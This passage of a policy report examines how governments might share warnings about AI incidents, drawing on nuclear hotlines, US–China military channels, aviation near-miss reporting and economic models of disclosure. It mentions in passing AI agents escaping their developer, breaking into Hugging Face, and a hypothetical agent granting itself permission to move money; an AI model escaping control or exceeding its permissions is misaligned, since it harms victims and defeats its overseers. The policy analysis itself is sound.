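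### Accident notices and launch notices

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a list of events that require a message, which the hotline had lacked. Under their agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, each must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The same applies if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or there are signs of interference with those systems, when either could create such a risk. Each must also announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

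The word "unexplained" would be valuable in an AI agreement. It means a government has to send a message even if it doesn't know whose weapon is involved, and can do so without admitting that the weapon is its own. In the days after the Hugging Face break-in, nobody yet knew whose agents were involved, so a rule limited to incidents involving a country's own models would not have required Washington to do anything. A rule that covered unexplained attacks by AI agents could have applied at once if the attack was serious enough.

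The United States and the Soviet Union kept the hotline for their leaders and in 1987 agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres for routine business. The centres began work in 1988, and the American one is in the State Department. Their staff exchange standard notices day and night. Under an agreement of May 1988, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

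Launch notices are easy to agree on because the trigger is precise and the other side would see the launch anyway. Other countries can't see a company's risky test of an AI model unless something goes wrong, so a notice would tell them something new, and governments would be much less willing to give one.

A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia weeks in advance, but the message did not reach Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. The crews soon saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

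The closest precedent for an AI channel dates from 2013, when the United States and Russia agreed to also use the risk reduction centres for serious cyber incidents. They also set up a telephone line between senior security officials. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the centres to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia gave a non-committal answer. The channel worked, but a private complaint about deliberate hacking was unlikely to get a frank reply.

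| Arrangement | When to send a message | How fast | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Whenever a leader chooses | Prompt delivery to the other leader | Not required |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear incidents, alarms on warning systems, some launches | Immediately for incidents and alarms; beforehand for launches | Either side may ask for information |
| Launch agreement, 1988 | Every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before | Not required |

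### The joint data centre

In June 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a joint data exchange centre in Moscow. American and Russian officers would have worked there together, sharing data on missile launches around the world from each country's satellites and radars in near real time. If one side's system raised an alarm, its officers could have asked their counterparts in the room whether they saw anything.

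The United States and Russia had already monitored missile launches together successfully. In late 1999, both governments feared that computers would mishandle the date change and falsely show an attack. Russian officers therefore spent a few weeks at an American air base in Colorado, watching launch data with American personnel. They saw Russia fire short-range missiles at Chechnya and could tell that the missiles did not threaten the United States.

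The permanent centre never opened. The two governments had chosen a site but could not agree on who would pay taxes on imported equipment or be liable for accidents during the work. They then lost the political will to settle these details because of a quarrel over American missile defences. The temporary centre had needed far less negotiation and had a fixed deadline.

A joint centre for AI would face a worse problem than taxes, because a foreign government doesn't have its own copy of an AI company's logs. With a missile launch, both sides' satellites can detect it, so officers can compare their data. Officers at an AI centre could still examine data from the victims' networks together, if the victims agreed.

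### The record of US–China military lines

China and the United States have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998. It failed its first test in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. President Clinton called to apologise, but President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from him until a week after the bombing.

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. American diplomats and commanders telephoned their Chinese contacts for hours, but nobody answered or called back. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

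In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link. Officials have to arrange calls in advance, so it is closer to a secure line for scheduled calls than to a hotline. In 2015 the ministries added a procedure for using it in a crisis.

Calls between the two countries' armed forces have sometimes helped. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, learned of intelligence that China feared an American attack. He called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and told him none was coming. He called again in January 2021, after rioters stormed the US Capitol.

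China has also cut off contact in protest. It cancelled three sets of military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Talks between the top commanders resumed only in December 2023.

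Since then China has shown some interest in voluntary notices. In September 2024 it told the United States in advance that it would fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, although the two countries have no agreement on launch notices. At the September 2026 summit, the two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the one-page Chinese statement gives few details.

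The calls in 1999, 2001 and 2023 each failed just after an incident for which at least one government blamed the other. Milley's calls went through when neither side had anything to apologize for. This is a bad sign for the AI channel, because a serious AI incident will usually involve a company in one country and victims in the other.

### Why officials leave a line unused

The person who answers a hotline may have no authority to say anything. Chinese officers generally cannot discuss a sensitive incident with foreigners until the party leadership has settled on a position, which can take longer than the emergency lasts. In an AI incident, an American official might not know the facts, because they would be held by a private company that might not have reported them.

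A government can also refuse to talk in order to send a message. In March 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao Zedong. The operator in Beijing called him a revisionist and would not connect him. American officials tend to see a hotline as safety equipment that should work best when relations are worst, while Chinese officials have often treated contact as part of the relationship, to be withdrawn when the other side behaves badly.

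China is also wary of military hotlines because a reliable one may encourage the American flights near its coast that it wants to stop. Those flights are less risky if a phone call can keep any collision from escalating. A critic could object to the AI channel on similar grounds, because governments that expect to contain accidents by phone may let their companies take more risks.

Designers could reduce these obstacles by requiring the duty officer to confirm within an hour that a message has arrived and that somebody is looking into it. Confirming this would not commit the government to any version of events, so the officer would not need permission from above. Regular test messages would also help. The hourly tests between Moscow and Washington showed that the equipment worked and that someone was awake at the other end. If either side had stopped answering, the other would have noticed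 before a crisis.

### Whether a crisis line should come first

Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before their first AI crisis. The Beijing analyst Wang Zichen told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stable relations less dependent on the two leaders. A hotline is inexpensive, and neither government has to slow its industry or give up export controls to have one.

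It could also prevent retaliation for an AI accident. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and shut down part of an American power grid, American officials would probably suspect the Chinese state. A call from Beijing might stop them from retaliating, but only if they believed it, and a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Beijing would be more convincing if it sent the passwords and server addresses the agent was using, because an attacker would not want to help stop the attack.

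Others think the channel could give the rival intelligence. A warning that an unreleased model has escaped confirms that the model exists and indicates what it can do. A question can also reveal what the side asking it has detected. The risk is real, but senders choose their own words and can leave out how the model works, so it is a better argument for short messages than for having no channel.

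False reassurance is a more serious worry. Politicians can point to a hotline as proof that they have dealt with a danger, even if nobody has decided what the hotline is for. In May, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists, discussed the uncertain promise of the newly announced channels. The record since 1999 gives good reason to expect little from a US–China line until it has carried real messages.

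Some critics want limits on AI development rather than a hotline. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. On this view, a hotline is of little use against a system that neither government can stop. That is probably right about the worst cases, but a hotline would still help with smaller ones, and it need not prevent governments from agreeing on limits. Less than seven weeks after the hotline memorandum, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they had been negotiating about tests for years, whereas Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

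The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main forum for AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A narrow incident line is compatible with both positions, which may be why the two governments could agree on it.

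The most convincing criticism is that neither government has the right institution behind the line. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how differently the two governments staffed the earlier talks. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States and treated AI mainly as a security and technology issue. Several Chinese technology and planning agencies had only supporting roles, and China seemed to see the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship. In 2026 finance and trade officials took over, so the people who met in Geneva may not be the ones who answer a call.

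China has no single equivalent of the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its AI safety association, which began work in 2025, is a network of universities, companies and research institutes. But China has an advantage in collecting information, because its rules have required companies since November 2025 to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. Those rules concern damage to networks and may not cover an AI agent that attacks someone abroad. The American centre has more experience of testing frontier models but cannot order a company to report an accident.

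Before their leaders meet in Miami, the two governments could each name an office that is open at all hours and send a first test message. The United States would also need a way to get facts from its companies within a day. Otherwise, Chinese officials calling about a runaway American AI agent might reach someone who knows less about it than they do.

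## Multilateral proposals for sharing AI warnings

A line between Washington and Beijing would not carry warnings to the other 190 or so countries, many of which depend on American or Chinese models. In autumn 2026, other governments made three proposals that would include at least some of these countries, though none would create a duty to warn.

| | Call for Control | Singapore's pilot | Paris Declaration |
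|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September | 28 October | 9 November |
| First backers | 20 countries and the European Commission | Singapore | 9 countries and 9 companies |
| Events covered | Serious safety incidents | Serious failures and near misses that users of AI encounter | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and early signs of serious harm |
| On sharing | Governments should share reports | Interested countries should try exchanging reports | Sharing is valuable, and a mechanism is worth exploring |
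| Deadline for a warning | None | None | None |

### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Its first signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan were not on the first list. Other leaders can still add their names.

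The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and be more open, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The text contains nothing else on warnings. It does not define a serious incident, mention near misses or name a recipient for the reports. The signatories "call for" these measures but do not commit to any of them, although many of the governments they address are their own.

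Their last and more unusual request is for UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Governments would then meet when a model became able to do something dangerous, rather than waiting for it to cause harm. A safety institute could raise the alarm based on a test result, without any company having to admit to an accident. But the thresholds would have to be agreed on, and a developer might not want its rivals to know that it had crossed one.

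In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, went further and proposed a watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten the requirements on them, as Zaidi (2026) reports in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*.

### Singapore's pilot in five steps

Wong's next proposal, a trial of international incident reporting, was much more modest. He made it on 28 October at a virtual meeting that Norway and Finland hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he said the world's knowledge of frontier models' safety comes from the companies that build them. Businesses and governments that use the models also see serious failures and near misses, but existing rules may not require anyone to report them.

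Suppose a bank in Kenya uses an AI agent to answer questions about payments, and the agent gives itself permission to move money. A clerk notices before it moves any. The pilot could then work like this:

1. Agree on categories. The participating countries decide which events count, for example an agent that gives itself new permissions.
2. Record. They agree on what a report should contain. In this case, it might name the model and describe what the agent did and how the clerk caught it.
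3. Exchange securely. Kenya's government collects the report from the bank and sends it to the other countries over a protected channel.
4. Test. After a trial period, officials check whether the reports were useful and what kept people from sending them.
5. Decide. Only then do the countries consider a wider framework.

The first two steps could go quickly, because the OECD already has definitions and a form, and Wong wants participants to build on existing work. He also suggested that small groups of countries from different regions lead the work on particular tools.

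Participation would be voluntary, and the exchange would respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). If product names count as commercially sensitive, a report could leave out which AI agent was involved, and a bank in Norway that uses the same agent could do little with it.

The pilot's main advantage is that it could start without the United States or China. If four countries each had one odd report about the same American model, they could discover the pattern by comparing reports, even if the developer had told nobody. But users see only what an agent does to them, not the developer's logs that explain it. They also can report only what they recognise, and the Philadelphia police did not recognise a false tip from an AI for what it was.

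Singapore also seems to want a scheme that rival countries could join. In September, one of its ministers, Tan Kiat How, told a forum on China that countries with different approaches to regulation could still find common ground on incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

### What near-miss reporting in aviation depends on

Wong compared the pilot to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. His digital minister, Josephine Teo, had already said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

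The best-known reporting system began after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration invited crews to report mistakes and promised not to punish those who did. Many crews did not trust an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over crews, took over collecting the reports. It now receives about 100,000 a year.

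The system depends on two protections. NASA removes names and other identifying details before passing anything on, and the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it will normally waive the penalty, provided the mistake was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents.

The published outlines of Singapore's pilot cover confidentiality but not whether companies could be punished for what they report. A Kenyan bank, for example, might fear that its own regulator would ask why it had given an AI agent access to customers' payments. Participating governments would therefore need to promise not to use a near-miss report to fine the company that sent it. They would also need a body that cannot fine anyone to collect the reports, as NASA does for US aviation. A safety institute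 without enforcement powers would suit this role better than the EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act.

An annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation requires a country where an accident or serious incident happens to quickly notify several others, including the country where the manufacturer designed the aircraft. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a country such as Kenya would notify the country where the developer is based. Singapore's pilot could start with this rule, since passing on a complaint about a foreign product would cause a government little embarrassment.

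Warnings are harder to get from the country that designed the product. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA estimated that the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix its software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The estimate became public only in December 2019, nine months after a second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia. Despite decades of good reporting habits, the regulator withheld its most alarming figure about an important national product. The US government would face the same temptation to withhold a warning about a frontier AI model.

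### The Paris Declaration

Both governments and companies signed the text of 9 November, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Canada calls it a "Paris call" in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The first countries to sign were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The first companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. They include both the company whose agents escaped in July and the company those agents broke into. Google, Meta and xAI were missing, as were all Chinese developers and the American and Chinese governments. Together, the first signatories of the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration include eight of the ten members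 of the safety institutes' network, all except South Korea and the United States.

The section on warnings opens firmly. Researchers, companies and governments alike "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The wording becomes weaker as the details become more specific:

| Measure | How firmly the signatories commit to it |
|---|---|
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments "commit to offer" them |
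| Ways to shut a model down, including during training | Developers "commit to implement" them |
| Publication of non-sensitive test findings in a standard format | Signatories "agree to" this |
| Rapid alert systems | They are "essential", but nobody undertakes to build one |
| Common incident categories and timely sharing | Signatories "recognize the value" of these |
| A cooperation mechanism | Signatories see value in "exploring whether" one would help |

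The range of events is broad. Besides serious cyber and AI control incidents, it includes "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which is wider than California's law or the EU's. The break-in at Hugging Face would count, and the message board that an OpenAI team saw agents using in May might too. Companies and governments could share warnings among themselves or with each other. But recognising the value of sharing would not commit OpenAI to telling anyone if the same thing happened tomorrow, or Britain if another of its tests attacked a foreign software project.

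The promise about whistleblowers may matter most for warnings. If a company's managers keep an incident quiet, a government can still learn about it from an engineer who can safely report it. The declaration leaves open whether the government would then warn others.

French President Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message on 23 November that companies should have to agree to the declaration's principles before they can sell in a market, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A large market could put real pressure on companies with this requirement. But under the present wording, a developer could meet the condition on incidents by agreeing that sharing information is a good idea.

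The voluntary nuclear guidelines of 1984 helped negotiators write a treaty quickly after Chernobyl because they already set out what a state should report. A defender of the declaration could cite them as a precedent, but the comparison is limited because the Paris signatories have not yet specified what states should report.

### The American objection to global rules

President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He accepted that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. In the United States, he has relied largely on companies to manage them. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the agreement he had AI executives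 sign in September as focused mainly on self-regulation.

The objection has some force against a global regulator, because most of the countries writing its rules would have no frontier developer and would lose little if the rules were too strict. However, they would share the damage if the rules were too weak.

That objection applies much less to warnings. A government that receives one gains no power over the sender's companies, and the United States has already agreed to a channel with China, its main rival, for incidents. Trump's position is hard to reconcile with the institution that the Call for Control proposes, but not with Singapore's pilot. The United States may still decline to join the pilot, since many of the reports would be complaints about American products.

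### China's proposals

China has proposed more international arrangements for AI than any other major power. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, includes respect for national sovereignty among its principles. The plan's passage on safety calls for a system of risk testing, the sharing of information about threats, and mechanisms to respond to emergencies. The plan does not specify which threats a country should report, to whom or how soon.

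At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way to coordinate development strategies, rules and technical standards, and to help poorer countries use AI. Warnings have not been prominent in the plans. In Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping repeated the call for shared rules and standards, as EconoTimes notes.

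The most detailed Chinese text on incidents is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in 2024 and Chinese agencies revised in September 2025. It recommends tracking vulnerabilities and incidents, sharing information about them and preparing emergency responses. But this sharing is mainly among developers, service providers and technical bodies within China. The revised version also covers loss of control more fully, so Chinese officials and foreign counterparts who share that concern now have a published document they can both refer to.

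An earlier Chinese initiative, from 2023, asks AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they sell it, which may well appeal to governments that depend on foreign models. Sovereignty also lets each government decide what to disclose, as China did during SARS and again during COVID-19. A promise from China to share threat information would be more convincing if it specified which events would trigger sharing.

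If the new organisation started handling warnings, the world might have one network without China and another without the United States. A country that belonged to both could pass messages between them, but under originator control it would need the sender's consent each time.

### What the UN offers

At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The UN has two new bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence once a year and publish shorter briefs in between. The United States and one other country voted against appointing them. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others compare experiences. It first met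 for two days in Geneva in July, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

Neither body can deliver an urgent warning, because neither has an office that receives alerts. They are better suited to sharing lessons. The panel could also settle what counts as an AI incident.

Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism at a Security Council meeting on 23 September. At the same meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities and threats (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). OpenAI had recently reported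 a breach of an Australian government website by emailing a public inbox.

The Security Council could in theory order states to warn each other, since it can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto such an order. No other UN body requires such warnings. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an overview that predates the autumn's proposals, lists no existing initiative on emergency response.

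UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks at a summit in Barbados on 23 November. He said it should include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight. He also said greater openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, and he wants the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate it.

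### What countries without frontier developers want

The Future of Life Institute expects many countries not at the frontier to join an AI regime only if they share in the benefits. Leaders of such countries discussed fairly specific benefits in Barbados, where participants proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. Guterres suggested a global fund to build expertise and said the summit could help countries test whether AI works safely in local conditions.

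The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, also wanted more control. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and that her government needed a "kill switch" to shut out the company's models in an emergency. She said the switch should be a condition of the sale.

Some of these wishes appear in the autumn texts, but mostly without the means to fulfil them:

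| What these countries want | What the texts contain |
|---|---|
| Expertise and the ability to test models | The Call for Control asks governments to ensure access in all regions. The Paris signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a shared public repository. |
| Computing power and money | Neither text offers any. The processor pools and the fund are proposals from Barbados. |
| A way to cut off a model | Paris developers commit to having shutdown mechanisms, which the developers would control. |
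| Compensation for harm from abroad | Paris governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. |

The repository is the most concrete proposal. Officials in Barbados could learn from it that a model has weak safeguards, but they would still need staff able to judge whether the finding applied to the country's banks. None of the texts gives the officials a right to test an unreleased model.

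Mottley's switch would make warnings more useful by giving governments a way to act on them. If officials in Barbados heard that an agent was attacking banks, they could cut off the model at once, without waiting for a company in California to answer. But using the switch would be dangerous if the country's hospitals ran on the same model, and it would not stop an agent that attacked from servers abroad. Barbados could require the switch in its own contracts without a treaty, but a supplier might refuse because the market is small. Barbados would therefore do better to bargain together with its neighbours.

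In return, these countries can offer reports of AI failures in their languages. The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief about testing AI in more of the world's languages. allAfrica reports that models perform far worse in many of them, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe. People who speak those languages will notice failures that developers miss. Their governments could share the reports freely or withhold them until they get something in exchange, as Indonesia did with virus samples.

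### Follow-up by December 2026

Norway and Finland announced after the October meeting that experts from interested countries would continue the work, but gave no timetable. EconoTimes notes that their joint statement did not say anyone had accepted Singapore's pilot or that it would go ahead. By early December, no government appeared to have announced a start date.

By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Declaration, according to Macron. Britain and Norway, two of the first signatories, agreed on 12 November to cooperate more closely on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The signatories have not announced who will explore the cooperation mechanism, or by when.

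In Barbados, the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Governments can discuss the subject again when the Global Dialogue meets in New York in 2027. No government is publicly known to have sent a warning under any of the three proposals.

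## Why governments share or withhold warnings

Financial intelligence units send foreign authorities more than 100,000 unprompted disclosures a year, but nobody has publicly reported a formal AI warning between governments. What governments gain or lose by sharing a warning explains this difference better than binding rules do. Many of the financial disclosures are not legally required, and Russia has never acknowledged the 2017 ruthenium release even though it belongs to the nuclear convention. The tables compare the rules in seven cases, then the incentives and results.

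| Case | Trigger | Obligation | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents of 2026 | None between governments | None between governments, some duties for companies | None between governments | None between governments |
| Nuclear accidents | A release that could affect safety in another state | Treaty duty | "Forthwith" | No formal penalty |
| Disease outbreaks | A listed disease, or two yes answers in a decision tree | Binding regulations | 24 hours after assessment | No formal penalty, but the WHO can tell others |
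| Finance | A suspicious payment or a troubled bank | Mostly agreements between agencies | None for volunteered warnings | Suspension, but not for failing to volunteer a warning |
| Safety institutes and the OECD | None | None | None | None |
| US–China channel | An undefined "incident" | Political pledge | None | None |
| Multilateral proposals | Serious incidents, sometimes near misses | Political calls and pledges | None | None |

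| Case | Can others detect the event? | Reward for reporting | Cost of reporting | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents of 2026 | Victims may see the damage but not its source | Little | Embarrassment for a company or safety institute | No known formal warning |
| Nuclear accidents | Yes, if radiation crosses a border | Public reassurance | Embarrassment, possible claims for compensation | Japan reported the same day in 2011, Russia stayed silent in 2017 |
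| Disease outbreaks | Often, through travellers, doctors and the press | Medical help, sometimes vaccines | Travel and trade restrictions | Faster discovery, no clear gain in public announcements |
| Finance | Seldom | Information in return | Low for a private customer, high for a national bank | Many tips about customers, poor warnings about banks |
| Safety institutes and the OECD | Only in models they can test | Shared methods and software | Low for methods, higher for dangerous findings | Three joint tests, no known warnings |
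| US–China channel | Seldom | Less risk of retaliation | A rival learns about capabilities | No known use |
| Multilateral proposals | Users notice some failures | Other countries' reports | Embarrassment and commercial harm | No known warnings |

### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a government knows about an incident and has to decide whether to tell another government. It should send a warning if

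B + p × L > C

B is the benefit to a government of sharing a warning, including help with containing the damage, goodwill, and a better chance of receiving warnings in future. C is what it loses by sharing, such as through trade restrictions, embarrassment or lost business for a national company. If the government keeps quiet, p is the chance that others will discover the incident and trace it, and L is what the government loses if that happens. L usually includes any formal penalty, the trust lost by having kept quiet, and most of C, because the trade restrictions come anyway.

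The numbers below are invented and are in millions of dollars, though a minister would also count political damage. The visible incident could be a radioactive cloud. In the hidden incident, an AI agent has broken into a foreign company's server and left clear traces only in the logs of the agent's developer.

| | Visible incident | Hidden incident |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of telling (B) | 20 | 20 |
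| Chance of discovery (p) | 90% | 10% |
| Loss if discovered (L) | 80 | 80 |
| B + p × L | 92 | 28 |
| Cost of telling (C) | 60 | 60 |
| Decision | Warn | Stay silent |

Any one of four changes would make the government disclose the hidden incident:

| Change | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection by others | 10% | more than 50% |
| Lower cost of telling | 60 | less than 28 |
| Higher benefit of telling | 20 | more than 52 |
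| Higher loss if discovered | 80 | more than 400 |

Smaller changes can persuade the government to warn when they are combined. A 30% chance of discovery, a benefit of 25 and a cost of 45 would be enough together, although none would be enough alone. Heavier penalties are the least promising option when others seldom discover incidents. At a 10% chance of discovery, every extra $10 million in penalties adds only $1 million to the expected cost of silence.

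### What other governments can infer from silence

In this model, silence costs nothing until somebody discovers the incident. But other governments may become suspicious simply because a government has said nothing.

Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) credit the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom with independently showing in 1981 that suspicion about withheld information can lead to full disclosure. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot lie about them. If the salesman can communicate at no cost and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

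In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a Stanford lecture, Smith uses students' grades to illustrate what economists call unravelling. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. Employers will assume that the others average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 gains by revealing their grades too. The rest now average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs, and this continues until everyone has disclosed. If governments behaved like these students, those with no AI incidents would prove it, those with minor incidents would admit them to avoid suspicion of something worse, and soon only governments hiding a disaster would stay silent.

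Governments do not behave this way, partly because disclosure is a burden. If revealing a grade set a student back by the equivalent of half a grade point, Smith's formula implies that only students above 3.0 would do it. Employers would assume that the students who stayed silent averaged 2.5, which is what a student with a 3.0 would be left with after disclosing. A government with a fairly harmless incident may likewise prefer some suspicion to the trouble of explaining itself. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds that silence can be the safer choice for a company unsure what its audience wants. A government's warning may reach allies, rivals, investors and voters, who all want different things.

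The other reason matters more for AI. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye 1985) examines why managers withhold news even when releasing it would not hurt their company's earnings. One answer, as Smith explains, is that investors do not know whether a manager has any news, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and appear to have none.

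Suppose a country's AI companies have a serious incident in 10 months out of 100, and the government learns what happened in only 30% of months. It publishes proof whenever it knows that a month had no incident, which it does for 27 of the 90 quiet months. It says nothing in the other 73 months, including all 10 with an incident. Another government that hears nothing should put the chance of an incident at about 14%, only slightly above the original 10%. If the first government knew the truth in 90% of months, it would announce 81 quiet months and say nothing in 19, and the chance of an incident in a silent month would be about 53%.

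A law that makes companies report AI risks to their own government also puts pressure on that government to speak to others abroad. As long as Washington has little right to companies' information about these risks, foreign officials can infer almost nothing from its silence about an American company, because it may not know of any problem.

### Malani and Laxminarayan's model of outbreak reporting

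*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) models how a country decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks and whether to report one it finds. In the model, a report brings medical help from the WHO and trade sanctions from other countries. The country reports if the help prevents more harm at home than the sanctions cause.

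For example, suppose an epidemic would cost the country $1 billion, and help would reduce the chance of an epidemic from 40% to 10%. The help is worth $300 million, so a country that expects $400 million in sanctions will hide the outbreak. Sanctions can be that large. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost production.

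The WHO and the trading partners cannot easily solve this by coordinating, because the WHO controls the reward and the punishment is up to many separate governments and consumers. The WHO also cannot credibly threaten to withhold help from a country that has reported an outbreak, because letting the disease spread would defeat its purpose.

Sanctions imposed before any report can also make a country more willing to report. In 2005 Vietnam banned poultry imports from 16 countries as a precaution against bird flu. Suppose the country in the example already loses $150 million to such precautions. Reporting then costs it only another $250 million, which is less than the help is worth, so it reports. A government that restricted all unaudited foreign AI agents would similarly reduce the extra losses from admitting an incident, but it would also punish countries that had done nothing wrong.

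*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), the published version of the model, finds that better tests for a disease may not lead to more reporting, because other countries take a report based on a reliable test more seriously and restrict trade more. Informal monitoring by outsiders is less likely to discourage disclosure. In AI, a government with an excellent test for models but no protection from the consequences may likewise prefer not to run it. This is a reason to improve victims' ability to trace agents as well as governments' ability to test models.

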